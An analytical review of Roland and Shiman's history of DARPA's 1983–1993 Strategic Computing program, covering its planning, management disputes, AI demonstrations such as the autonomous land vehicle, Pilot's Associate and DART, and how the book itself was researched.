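# Roland and Shiman's history of DARPA's Strategic Computing program

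## How the program was planned, sold and organised, 1981–1985

Between 1983 and 1993 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds risky research, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a program that tried to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. In *Strategic Computing*, the historians Roland and Shiman (2002) examine why DARPA created the program, how it worked and what it achieved.

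Roland and Shiman found no accounting of the program's cost during their research, so in 1998 Alex Roland requested one under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon sent two undated documents, which itemise $41.8 million under one DARPA account code and $958.6 million under another, for a total of $1,000,417,775.68. Neither document shows whether DARPA had paid the money out or only committed it. Secret funds also passed through the same budget, and Elias Kallis, a former DARPA official, could only estimate that about as much secret money entered the budget as left it.

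### DARPA before the program

President Eisenhower created DARPA (called ARPA until 1972) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, partly to restrain the armed services, which were competing over missiles and space. By 1981 it had a budget of $576.2 million and a staff of only 147. About half were program managers, who each choose, fund and oversee research projects in one field.

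Its computing arm, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers to become partners in human thinking. IPTO worked informally. A program manager might telephone a researcher, agree on a project and then receive a proposal that he had in effect already approved. Most of the money went to a few universities, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and came with few conditions. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". The system was clubby, but it produced shared computers, computer graphics and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

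The Vietnam War turned Congress against this sort of freedom. In 1970 the Mansfield amendment barred the Pentagon from research without a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the Pentagon kept its stricter policies. In 1975 George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, became director of DARPA. He asked six questions about every proposal, including what would count as success and what the milestones and "mid-term exams" would be. A delegation of AI researchers told him, as he remembered it, that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He thought that was irresponsible. He cut speech research drastically when it missed its targets, and he pushed other AI projects toward military uses. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 percent of IPTO's money had gone to basic research and 40 percent to applied work. Under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed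 while the total stayed flat, so funding for basic research fell.

### Kahn's push and Cooper's pull

Robert Kahn, an engineer who had helped design the ARPANET and then, with Vinton Cerf, the internet's basic protocols, wanted that money back. He took over IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had reached $82 million. Kahn wanted far more, because he believed that three fields were ready to advance at the same time and that progress in each could help the next.

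The first area was chips. Manufacturers were learning to put between 10,000 and 100,000 transistors on a single chip, and gallium arsenide, a possible replacement for silicon, promised up to six times the speed and better resistance to the electromagnetic effects of a nuclear explosion. The second area was computer architecture. Nearly all computers followed a design that John von Neumann had proposed in the 1940s, in which one processor fetches an item from memory, works on it and sends it back before starting on the next. As switches got faster, the time items took to travel between memory and processor began to limit speed, and packing the parts closer together to shorten the distance made them overheat. Parallel processing, which splits a computation among many processors working at the same time, looked like the solution.

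AI stood to gain from better chips and parallel machines. The argument was that AI had failed to keep its early promises because computers were too weak. By one estimate, the human brain performs 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second, while a large computer of the late 1970s managed about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>. Combining better chips with parallel machines was expected to narrow this gap and lead to intelligent software.

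That last step holds only if weak hardware was what had held AI back, and it is hard to tell how many defence experts thought so. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that the Defense Science Board, a panel of civilian advisers to the Pentagon, ranked AI second on its list of promising technologies in the summer of 1981. But Roland and Shiman report that machine intelligence came eighth out of seventeen in the board's study that summer. They also find it remarkable, in hindsight, that Kahn made so little of the personal computer. The Apple II had been on sale since 1977, and competition in this new market would eventually pay for far more research than DARPA's billion dollars.

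Robert Cooper became director of DARPA in July 1981 and promised to stay four years. He had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and he thought DARPA's computing money bought too many paper studies from universities and too few products from industry. He liked Kahn's idea at once, but the two disagreed about how such a program should work.

Kahn believed in technology push, the idea that if you fund good research broadly, uses will follow. He thought nobody could say in advance what those uses would be or when they would come, and he liked to say that asking was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper believed in technology pull, in which a military use comes first and sets the research agenda. He also had to defend the budget, which meant explaining why the program needed $700 million rather than $600 million, what the extra money would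 buy, and how anyone would know whether the work was on course.

Kahn's colleagues blamed NASA for this way of thinking. The moon landing had been an engineering project built on known or foreseeable capabilities, so its managers could lay out the steps and date them. Nobody knew what steps would lead to machine intelligence. This reply seems fair, but it does not answer Cooper's last question, because a manager who sets no milestones cannot tell whether research is slow or going nowhere.

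In late 1981 and 1982 the two men toured the country to test the idea. University researchers loved it, but companies were unenthusiastic, and Cooper remembered them as having "no vision". Roland and Shiman doubt that explanation because chip and computer firms were setting up several joint research ventures at the time. They think the companies more likely feared government red tape and antitrust suits, and wanted research to pay off within three to five years.

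### Three drafts and two pictures

Kahn's first draft, of September 1982, proposed funding three fields of research over six years, at a cost of $648 million to $730 million on top of what DARPA already spent on computing. He justified the money by pointing to Japan, which had announced a "Fifth Generation" of intelligent computers in October 1981. The draft listed AI under the odd label of "generic applications", meaning software for speech, planning or image understanding that many users could share. Specific military systems came last, and Kahn expected only one or two to be well under way within the six years. Roland and Shiman suspect from the wording that he was using Cooper's vocabulary to describe what he wanted to do anyway, and their suspicion fits what happened next.

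Cooper privately tried the idea out on members of Congress and their aides. They liked it but told him that a request of this size needed a clear, forceful case. Salisbury goes further, writing that Congress made concrete objectives and milestones a condition of funding. Cooper sent Kahn back to write another version.

The draft of May 1983, "Strategic Computing and Survivability", made substantial concessions. The program now had two phases over ten years, with $689 million for the first, and the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival. The draft named three applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle management system and a robot submarine. These would receive $130.5 million, about 19 percent of the first phase's budget. Kahn also committed himself to dates, including 1985 for a parallel computer with 100 processors and 1987 for one with 1,000. "Survivability" referred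 to electronics that could withstand a nuclear blast, which was the military argument for gallium arsenide.

Cooper still thought the plan was too cerebral to sell. In the late summer of 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper gave the job of rewriting it to Lynn Conway. She had just arrived from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she had made her name by helping to standardise chip design. Conway treated the assignment as a "clear and reset" and rewrote the plan with a small team in a contractor's offices about ten miles from DARPA. When Kahn returned, he considered the new version "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the time lines Cooper wanted, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the plan.

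This version, dated 28 October 1983, reversed Kahn's logic. Applications would now determine what the AI software had to do, the software would determine the architecture, and the architecture would determine the chips. A robot land vehicle replaced the submarine, so the army, air force and navy each had one application. The list of AI topics shrank from sixteen in the first draft and twelve in the second to four main ones: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgment by applying many if-then rules to facts). The first phase would cost about $600 million. Annual spending would start at $50 million and level off at $150 million, whereas in Kahn's first draft it had climbed to $225 million.

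Both the May and October plans contained two diagrams of the program, a pyramid and a time line. Kahn's pyramid, in its October form, had shared equipment and services at the bottom, then chips, architecture, AI and the three applications, with "machine intelligence technology" at the top. It showed progress rising through the layers but not when it would happen. The time line was closer to Cooper's way of thinking. It ran from left to right through definition, experiment, testing, demonstration and "transition", DARPA's word for handing a technology to industry or the armed services. Researchers could see a decade of support for their fields in the pyramid, while Congress could see deliveries in the time line.

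Roland and Shiman call these "incompatible representations" of one program and argue that the conflict ruled out success from the start. That may be too strong. Elsewhere in the book they allow that push and pull are "not entirely incompatible", and the October plan warned readers not to take its time lines as a fixed schedule. Even if the two are compatible in principle, the plan left a practical problem unsolved. Suppose a manager must start designing a robot vehicle in 1985 around chips and vision software due several years later. He can safely count on them arriving only if the research isn't very adventurous. Otherwise he will buy parts that already exist, and the vehicle will do nothing to drive new research. A July 1983 version of the plan had even said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which are hard to schedule.

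### Selling it

Researchers were the easiest to persuade, because the program was new money and nobody had to lose a grant to fund it. Congress was harder to persuade, and the argument there returned to Japan. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom IPTO had long supported, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that the Japanese were about to dominate AI. That April, Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the threat and ought to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested.

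Cooper and Kahn returned from a trip to Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but they still used the Japanese threat to argue for the program. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians in 1994. He said he had used the line "unabashedly" in private talks with legislators and had made the trip to collect material for it. This is not apparent from the documents alone, since the September 1982 draft bases its case for funding on Japan. By 1994 the Fifth Generation had failed to overtake the United States, so Cooper could easily have forgotten ever fearing it. Still, the admission does him little credit, which is a reason to believe it. Paul Losleben, then a DARPA program manager, thought Strategic Computing would never have happened without the Japanese project. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

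By then many people thought Strategic Computing was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan had announced that defence against ballistic missiles, soon known by that name or as "Star Wars", on 23 March 1983, three weeks before Strategic Computing went to Congress. Cooper claimed to have named both programs and linked them more than once in testimony, and the Strategic Computing plan listed missile defence among the tasks that would need automation. Critics concluded that one program was a front for the other.

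Cooper's transfers suggest instead that if either program was supporting the other at this stage, money and research were moving from DARPA to Star Wars. He and his superior, Richard DeLauer, did not believe that missile defence would work, and they feared it would take money from better projects. So Cooper moved DARPA's missile-defence research and its funding to the new Star Wars office. The book puts the sum at $300 million in one chapter and $400 million in another. The gallium arsenide work went too, since weapons in space would need chips that could survive an electromagnetic pulse. This relieved DARPA of an expensive commitment to a pilot production line, but Cooper later regretted the transfer. Strategic Computing had lost the technology that, five months before the final plan, had put "Survivability" into its title.

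The loudest protest came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had grown out of an electronic discussion of nuclear war at Conway's old laboratory. Its members objected that the applications would lead to "killer robots", machines that decide for themselves whom to shoot, and that no one could write software reliable enough to trust with nuclear weapons. Severo Ornstein, one of the leading critics, knew Kahn well because they had written the technical part of the winning ARPANET bid together in the 1960s. Salisbury quotes a 1984 article in which Ornstein and his co-authors attributed the plan to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and the exaggeration usual in scientific proposals.

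Members of the group trusted Kahn more than Cooper, and a Senate hearing in April 1984 settled their view of Cooper. Two senators pressed him on whether a president would have time to decide before an automatic system fired on Soviet missiles. Cooper lost his temper and accused one of them, Joseph Biden, of turning the hearing into a "carnival". The hearing did not hurt the program in the Pentagon, and according to Roland and Shiman, the group's opposition raised its standing there. Officers also saw walking war machines in the plan and liked them.

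Cooper and DeLauer had paid for a Defense Science Board study of military uses for the new computers, and its report of December 1984 endorsed DARPA's applications. Two panel members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented. They were quieter than the plan's other critics but had more technical authority. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 line of computers in the 1960s. Everett had helped build the computers of the national air defence network and was now president of the Mitre Corporation. Both doubted that AI was as mature as the plan assumed. Everett wrote that the military needed a better understanding of its own problems more than it needed computing power. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able", and he feared that a generation of gifted young scientists would waste their time on it. He recommended powerful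 microcomputers, which commercial firms were already developing.

Their objection cast doubt on both Kahn's belief that the field was ready and Cooper's choice of what to promise, and it suggested that neither founder of the program had listened very closely to the armed services. It also came too late, since the two objectors wrote their letters in March and May of 1984 and the report containing them appeared when the program was more than a year old.

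### Who was in charge?

Kahn meant to run Strategic Computing from memory, as he ran everything at IPTO. "He didn't ever write things down," Cooper recalled. His closest thing to a written plan was a grid of computer types against grant sizes, which ranged from about $50,000 for exploring an idea to more than $1 million for building a machine. He invited colleagues to fill in the squares but didn't tell them how much money belonged in each.

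Conway cared about process, meaning who would coordinate the parts and how researchers would come to share a goal. Her title was Assistant Director for Strategic Computing. Kahn took this to mean that she assisted him, but she seems to have thought she assisted Cooper, the director of DARPA. Cooper had dealt with her directly while Kahn was ill, and he did little to correct her. Kahn remembers Cooper calling the arrangement "creative tension". For the first half of 1984, Kahn and Conway fought for control and nobody led the program as a whole.

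In July Cooper moved it out of IPTO and into his own office, and he put a trusted aide, Charles Buffalano, between Kahn and Conway. That failed too, and in November 1984 he created a separate Engineering Applications Office under Clinton Kelly, who managed the robot vehicle, and sent Conway there. Roland and Shiman suggest that the move gave the applications a home from which to deal with the armed services, that it showed Cooper didn't trust Kahn to look after them, and that it kept Kahn and Conway apart. These explanations could all be true. The people building applications now worked in a different office from most of the people doing the research they were supposed to use.

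In the program's first year, DARPA awarded 39 research contracts and spent $49.1 million. Industry received 48.4 percent, other laboratories 8.6 percent and universities 43 percent, well above the 25 to 30 percent that the May 1983 draft had set aside for them. Chips took 29.8 percent, most of it for the gallium arsenide lines that were leaving the program. Shared equipment and services took 23.4 percent, architecture 19.1 percent, applications 14.7 percent and AI 13 percent. Although applications were supposed to drive the program, this spending looks much like Kahn's pyramid, filled from the bottom. The historians' explanation is that work on the lower layers was already under way and could use the money at once, while AI and the applications still needed defining.

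Spending the money had also become harder. Congress was campaigning against waste in defence contracts, and new laws in 1983 and 1984 required agencies to advertise for bids and limited their contact with likely bidders. This hampered IPTO, which had always relied on the telephone to arrange work. Losleben said that he had twice his old budget and was accomplishing less. The open calls for proposals drew three for the land vehicle, 92 for architecture and 72 for expert systems. DARPA let only one expert systems contract in 1984, and it went to a project that was not among the 72. Barry Leiner, who managed research on computer networks, declined to join the program because he feared that so large a sum would attract scrutiny.

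The founders left in 1985. Conway went to the University of Michigan in March, Cooper left on 5 July after serving his four years, and Kahn left in the autumn to start his own research organisation. The program had already stopped being a separate unit by February, and it did not become one again until June 1986.

The individual projects carried on, each with its own manager and a time line showing when its results would reach the others. Nobody at DARPA was responsible for checking that the results arrived as planned. The battle management team, for instance, planned to run its simulations on the Butterfly, a parallel computer that DARPA would not finish evaluating until the middle of 1986. If the machine was late, no one had the authority to reschedule all the work that depended on it.

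## Artificial intelligence and the military demonstrations, 1983–1993

The robot vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the battle management software all depended on expert systems. These systems store facts and rules in a knowledge base, which programmers build by interviewing specialists. A separate program, the inference engine, finds rules whose conditions match the facts, adds their conclusions to the facts and repeats the search.

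Suppose a navy system holds three facts: a destroyer's air compressor has failed, there is no spare on board, and the ship is due to escort a carrier on Friday. It also holds three rules:

- If a ship's compressor has failed and it has no spare, it cannot start its engines.
- If a ship cannot start its engines, it is not ready for sea.
- If a ship has an assignment and is not ready for sea, find a similar ship nearby that is.

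The facts trigger the rule about compressors, its conclusion triggers the rule about readiness, and after three steps the system proposes a replacement. It can also list the rules it used, so an officer can check the reasoning. The inference engine contains nothing specific to ships, so the same engine can diagnose patients if it is given rules about infections instead. Programmers call an engine without its rules a shell. One shell, EMYCIN, already existed; Stanford researchers had made it by removing the rules from a medical program called MYCIN.

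DARPA wanted a shell that any application could reuse, which Roland and Shiman call a "generic expert system". Saul Amarel, the AI researcher who succeeded Kahn in 1985, thought the phrase contradicted itself, since nobody is an expert in everything. The attraction was the labor a shell might save. MYCIN had taken 20 person-years to reach 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person-year, and planners expected systems with 30,000. At MYCIN's pace, one of those would take more than 1,200 person-years. A shell would supply the engine, which must have taken some of MYCIN's time, but somebody would still have to interview the specialists.

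### Two start-ups and a sceptic

Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at IPTO, chose a young California company called Teknowledge to build the shell. Lynn Conway insisted on a second contractor, so he added IntelliCorp, a few miles away. Edward Feigenbaum, who had warned about Japan in his book, had helped create both companies.

DARPA budgeted $1.8 million over two years for Teknowledge's ABE, an environment meant to make separately written programs work as one system. IntelliCorp received $1.3 million to extend KEE, a shell it had just begun selling. The contract called for planning, reasoning about hypothetical situations, explaining conclusions and much else. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one program.

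DARPA renewed both contracts in 1986, but neither company produced the generic tool. ABE arrived late and could not join its parts as promised. Teknowledge had written it in LISP, the usual language of AI research, while General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted programs in C, which was more common. DARPA's second contract ruled out paying to translate ABE into C. Roland and Shiman report that developers used ABE to model and assemble the pilot's assistant, but also that Teknowledge never made a version that worked on the program's applications. Presumably developers used it for design but not in the finished products.

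IntelliCorp built a demonstration program, OPUS, and put several of its features into later versions of KEE. Its research leader, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987, and the remaining staff worked on separate pieces without integrating them. Both companies went back to building custom systems for individual clients.

By then Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, had taken over the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO), which had absorbed IPTO in 1986. Investors were already losing patience with AI companies, but Schwartz's objection was more fundamental. He argued in a 1987 encyclopedia article that expert systems worked because programmers narrowed a problem and then wrote clever code for it. He saw no general principles that could carry over to the next problem, and without them a generic shell was impossible. On his first trip to the West Coast, he had each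 contractor stand at the far end of a hotel dining hall and justify the funding in fifteen minutes or less. "It was Kafkaesque," Fikes recalled. Schwartz let the two contracts continue with less money but refused to extend them, and he wanted whatever they could produce by the end of the 1990 fiscal year.

As a general policy, Schwartz also wanted DARPA to act less like a swimmer, who picks a destination and struggles toward it whatever the current, and more like a surfer, who waits for a wave. An IBM official had told him that the company spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japan in mainframe computers. Compared with sums like that, DARPA's money could make a difference only in a field that was already advancing. He thought AI was possible in principle but lacked both computing power and basic ideas, and that a crash program could not produce the ideas. He compared spending more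 on the existing methods to trying to row to the moon. ISTO's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

This is a good argument against crash programs, but a doubtful rule for an agency that exists to take risks. Somebody has to fund a field before it makes progress, and companies seldom will. Schwartz himself didn't follow the rule strictly. He put new money into neural networks and machine learning, which had fresh ideas but few products. Robert Simpson, one of his program managers, fought the cuts with a list of more than eighty AI systems in use or in prototype. He offered to fund the field for a decade for the price of one bomber. That helped persuade Craig Fields, who became director of DARPA in 1989, to restore much of the money for basic AI research in 1991. But the contractors came to agree with Schwartz about generic shells. Frederick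 Hayes-Roth, who had led the work on ABE, wrote in 1993 that the current technology had "no hope" of producing robust, general intelligence.

### What the land vehicle needed

The plan called for a scout vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, choosing its own route and reporting what it found. Its expert system would need about 6,500 rules and a firing rate of 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second, so the firing rate had to rise 70 to 140 times. Vision would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, about 250 to 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that computers in 1983 could execute. The computers also had to fit within 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

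Faster hardware could close the gap in firing rate by applying the same rules more often, although people would still have to write the extra 4,500 rules. It could also run instructions at the rate given in the plan for vision, but the vehicle would still need a procedure for telling a road from a shadow, and nobody had one that worked in all conditions. The plan's figure was an estimate of how fast such a procedure would have to run if someone invented it.

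In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the vehicle. If one participant's recollection is typical, the bidding had rewarded skills other than vision research. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro recalls a last-minute call to improve his team's 300-page proposal, which covered the problem, the company and the management plan but left out the technical approach.

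Martin Marietta tested the vehicle near Denver. It was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, with a video camera and, from late 1985, a laser scanner that measured distances. Roland and Shiman give these details of its main trials:

| Date | Course | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1,016 metres of fairly straight paved road | About 3.5 km/h | Finished in 1,060 seconds, with 870 metres under visual control |
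| November 1985 | Straight road, a sharp curve and a T-junction, then back again | Required: 3 km/h on the curve, up to 10 km/h on the straight | Passed without any blind driving, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
| Summer 1987 | Open country with gullies, bushes and rocks | Not given | Chose its own route from a digital map and avoided the obstacles |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic bins in the way | Average 14 km/h, top speed 20 km/h, up to 8 km/h around the bins | Met the speed target |

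DARPA claimed that the vehicle's first run was 100 times faster than that of any earlier autonomous vehicle. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the project with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving. The 1987 cross-country run was also new. But the vehicle's top speed that November, reached on a road, was a third of what the plan called for.

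### Engineering for the next demonstration

Clinton Kelly, who ran Strategic Computing's applications, believed that hard deadlines would pull the research forward. He asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable, thought their answers were too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected and reached a compromise with him, which they still considered too hard and he considered too easy. In late 1984, DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one on the schedule.

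Martin Marietta could not wait for new technology, so it bought most of the vehicle's parts off the shelf. The vision researchers whose work the vehicle was supposed to use were just getting started. Several did not have contracts until the spring or summer of 1985, and three more signed in 1986.

Detecting the road was much harder than anyone had expected. The vehicle's vision system mistook dirt on the tarmac for the edge of the road, and in autumn the glare of the low sun on polished pebbles also caused errors. The University of Maryland's first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat. A third program handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Faster computers would have helped with the speed problem,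 but researchers still had to write each program first.

Because another demonstration was always approaching, the engineers worked on whatever it required. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the team ran more than 400 tests. Roland and Shiman write that the vehicle had covered 100,000 miles by that April, which is hard to believe because the vehicle was only about a year and a half old and the distance would take 670 days of nonstop driving at 10 km/h.

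All this left outside researchers little time on a vehicle that was supposed to be their test bed. Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academics used, and had no connection to the ARPANET until at least late 1987.

On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best demonstration, a review panel visited Denver. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised the company's work but called the program "too much demo-driven" and said much of the effort went into "shopping" for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed. Few researchers came, and the test bed alone was to cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The army, which had never asked for a robot vehicle, showed little interest. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and white, which made it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in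 April 1988.

### The successor and NavLab

Ohlander had anticipated the problem, and in 1985 he drafted a plan for a "New Generation System" for each field of AI. One contractor in each field would combine everyone's components into a working system, away from the pressure of demonstrations, and deliver it to the application about every two years. Carnegie Mellon got the job for vision.

The full system never arrived. The officials who had asked for the plan left DARPA before adopting it, and Amarel, who had little faith in it, encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on its own vehicle. The contractors used different computers and programming languages, and components designed indoors tended to fail outdoors. Carnegie Mellon found it easier to write its own components. Simpson considered making cooperation a condition of funding but decided not to. Some software reached Denver in 1986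 and 1987, including a route planner and a library of image-processing routines.

Carnegie Mellon's own vehicle was NavLab, a converted Chevrolet van that carried computers, sensors and graduate students. Chuck Thorpe led the project. The university had offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million, with an option for three more, but budget cuts in 1986 left it with one. Early tests ran at ten centimetres a second, about a tenth of the land vehicle's speed in its first demonstration. The researchers had no audience, so they could drive that slowly, and they could try a risky method and change it the same afternoon if it failed. By November 1986 NavLab could follow the paths in a Pittsburgh park.

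### Pilots and admirals

The Pilot's Associate was to combine five expert systems, covering the aircraft's condition, the surrounding situation, tactics, mission planning and communication with the pilot. In February 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies paid part of the cost themselves, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

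At a demonstration in March 1988, McDonnell's system did poorly and Lockheed's did very well. DARPA, under political pressure to deliver usable products, then told the air force to stop experimenting and build something that would run on available computers in an existing aircraft. Officials called the final demonstration in June 1992 an "unqualified success", but Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

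Battle management went better. In 1986 DARPA and the navy set up a test room beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first system, FRESH, tracked which ships were ready and helped assign them. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the navy was using it routinely. A second system, CASES, which compared American and enemy forces, was also in use by the end of the decade.

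A shipboard version on the carrier *Carl Vinson* impressed the navy in 1986, although it could not keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they built it with invented data, and the navy removed the real data whenever it sent the software back.

The navy's involvement clearly helped, but its systems also had an easier task. Headquarters receives reports on a ship's readiness in words and numbers that rules can use directly, while the land vehicle had to extract facts from images.

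### Speech, language and vision

In January 1986 a Carnegie Mellon program could recognise 250 words in continuous speech from any speaker. By the autumn of 1989 the university's Sphinx system recognised 1,000 words with 94 percent accuracy, almost as fast as people spoke. The researchers used recordings to calculate how likely each sound was to produce a given signal and how often one word follows another, rather than trying to write down the rules of English. The word frequencies helped Sphinx choose between words that sound the same, such as "right" and "write", because people often say "turn right" but almost never "turn write".

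Roland and Shiman say that speech recognition exceeded the plan's targets and that systems with 10,000-word vocabularies were running by the end of the program. Other details in the book make this less clear. In 1990 the systems still could not handle noise or natural grammar, and the program's manager was aiming for 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993. The gains were large, but they did not yet fully benefit a pilot in a noisy cockpit.

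Work on natural language also did well and, according to Roland and Shiman, beat the plan's targets for vocabulary and errors. In 1986 the staff at Pearl Harbor could question FRESH in ordinary naval English through a program with a 5,000-word vocabulary, including names. Vision fell furthest short. In 1987 DARPA dropped its goal of having a machine carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993, and no general vision system emerged.

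### Did DART pay for everything?

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a late application, has a much grander reputation than the rest. It helped planners decide which ships and aircraft should carry an army and how to load them, and predict where delays would occur. People had done most of this by hand, over days or weeks. DART cut the time to hours and could offer more than one plan.

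Roland and Shiman write that the military used DART in 1990 to move the army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. An online encyclopedia entry, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, says a working prototype reached the military's transport command only as Operation Desert Storm began in 1991. If that is right, DART could have helped with only part of the build-up.

A US Department of Commerce report from the mid-1990s claimed that the deployment of DART alone had repaid all the government's spending on AI research over thirty years. Roland and Shiman repeat a much smaller claim, that DART "is said to" have justified what Strategic Computing spent on AI, but they name no source and give no figures. Testing either claim would require an estimate of what the war would have cost without DART, and people quote both without one. There is good evidence that DART saved planners' time, but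 no comparable evidence that it repaid the research.

### From Denver to driverless cars

DARPA returned to robot vehicles in the early 1990s, this time with the army's support. The new program helped pay for NavLab II, an army truck that reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. The truck used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted.

The documented link between that work and DARPA's driverless races is the people involved. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the first NavLab van, led Carnegie Mellon's teams. In March 2004 his entry went further than any other but covered only about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar race, with Stanford's ahead of two from Carnegie Mellon, and in November 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a race through mock city streets. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 with Sebastian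 Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and soon hired Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon. The project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in driverless cars.

The land vehicle itself is less clearly an ancestor. It combined a camera, a laser scanner and a digital map, as many driverless cars do, but Roland and Shiman trace its software only to two remotely driven test vehicles in 1986. Methods had also changed by the time of the races. Maryland's programmers had written a new procedure for each kind of road, whereas Stanford's winning car of 2005 used laser readings as it drove to train its camera software to recognise ground it could cross.

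## The book's making, verdict and reception, 1992–2026

DARPA paid for most of the research for this book assessing its own program. In March 1992, while Strategic Computing was still running, Keith Uncapher, a former IPTO contractor, contacted Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, about writing the program's history. Roland proposed to write 400 pages in three years, with Philip Shiman as his research associate.

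That November the two historians met Stephen Squires, who had managed the program's parallel computers and now ran the office that was paying for the book. In the preface, Roland remembers him as highly intelligent, boyish and imperious, with a permanent Disney World pass on a chain around his neck. Squires told them that the world was in the kind of crisis Isaac Asimov describes in his *Foundation* novels, and implied that computer researchers would bring civilisation through it. He wanted the book to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues and to tell the story from their point of view. The historians insisted on using other evidence as well. Roland came to think that each side had left the meeting believing the other had agreed.

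The contract took eight months to settle because Duke and DARPA's agents disagreed over who would control the findings. Duke wanted the contract to require the historians' "best effort" to explain the program. DARPA's agents wanted it to require an acceptable manuscript, which would presumably have let DARPA reject a history it disliked. Duke got its way when a new company took over as DARPA's agent. Eighteen months later the agent changed again and the argument resumed. The second contract, signed in February 1995, kept the "best efforts" wording but required the buyer's approval before publication.

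By then DARPA had dismissed Squires, after complaints that it favoured two makers of parallel computers. His permanent successor, Howard Frank, cancelled the history, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help DARPA's enemies. He relented, then changed his mind again. Roland heard that enough money to finish the work was already on its way, but nobody would confirm this in writing, so he ended the project himself. He and Duke covered the shortfall. Roland doesn't explain in the preface what became of the approval clause.

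Shiman left when the money ran out, after almost four years. He had done most of the research and drafted four of the ten chapters: one on parallel computers, one on the land vehicle, and two on the program's later years. The verdict seems to be mainly Roland's, since he writes in the preface that he reached his own conclusions.

### Garages, attics and interviews

DARPA had promised the historians free access to its records. It never explicitly refused them a file, but many files never came, and officials mostly laughed when the historians asked for e-mail. Roland thought officials could not understand why anyone wanted the material, and he saw no sign of a cover-up. Some records no longer existed. When DARPA moved offices in the early 1990s, the computing staff ignored repeated warnings to pack and left behind most of a roomful of records.

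Former officials had better papers at home, in garages, attics and basements. Ronald Ohlander, who had managed AI research, gave the historians all his e-mail from his years at DARPA. Lynn Conway brought several stacks of documents to her interview but then refused to show them because she had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Squires was keeping 60 or 70 boxes in a contractor's storeroom for a book of his own. Officially, the historians could open them only when he was there, but Shiman went back without him, got through about a dozen boxes and decided the papers were interesting but not essential.

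The written record is weighted towards people who kept and shared their papers. The interviews are uneven too. Roland and Shiman list 72 of their own, all but one from 1993 to 1995. They interviewed Kahn and Squires four times each but Cooper only once. They list no interviews with members of Congress or with Anthony Battista, the House staff member who had urged Cooper to spend more. Readers therefore largely have to trust Cooper's account of what legislators told him in private.

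The participants argued freely about technology but seldom criticised one another on the record. They also distrusted documents. When the historians cited one as evidence, the project's advisers dismissed it as written to please Congress. The historians then asked whether any document from the program could be taken at face value, and the advisers couldn't think of one. Roland and Shiman suspected a motive, because discrediting the documents gave the participants' memories more authority.

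They therefore checked interviews and documents against each other and sent drafts to people who had been involved in the program. Kahn returned comments in June 1995, and Ohlander and Uncapher also read the manuscript. Roland discloses that Clinton Kelly, who had run the program's applications, became a good friend.

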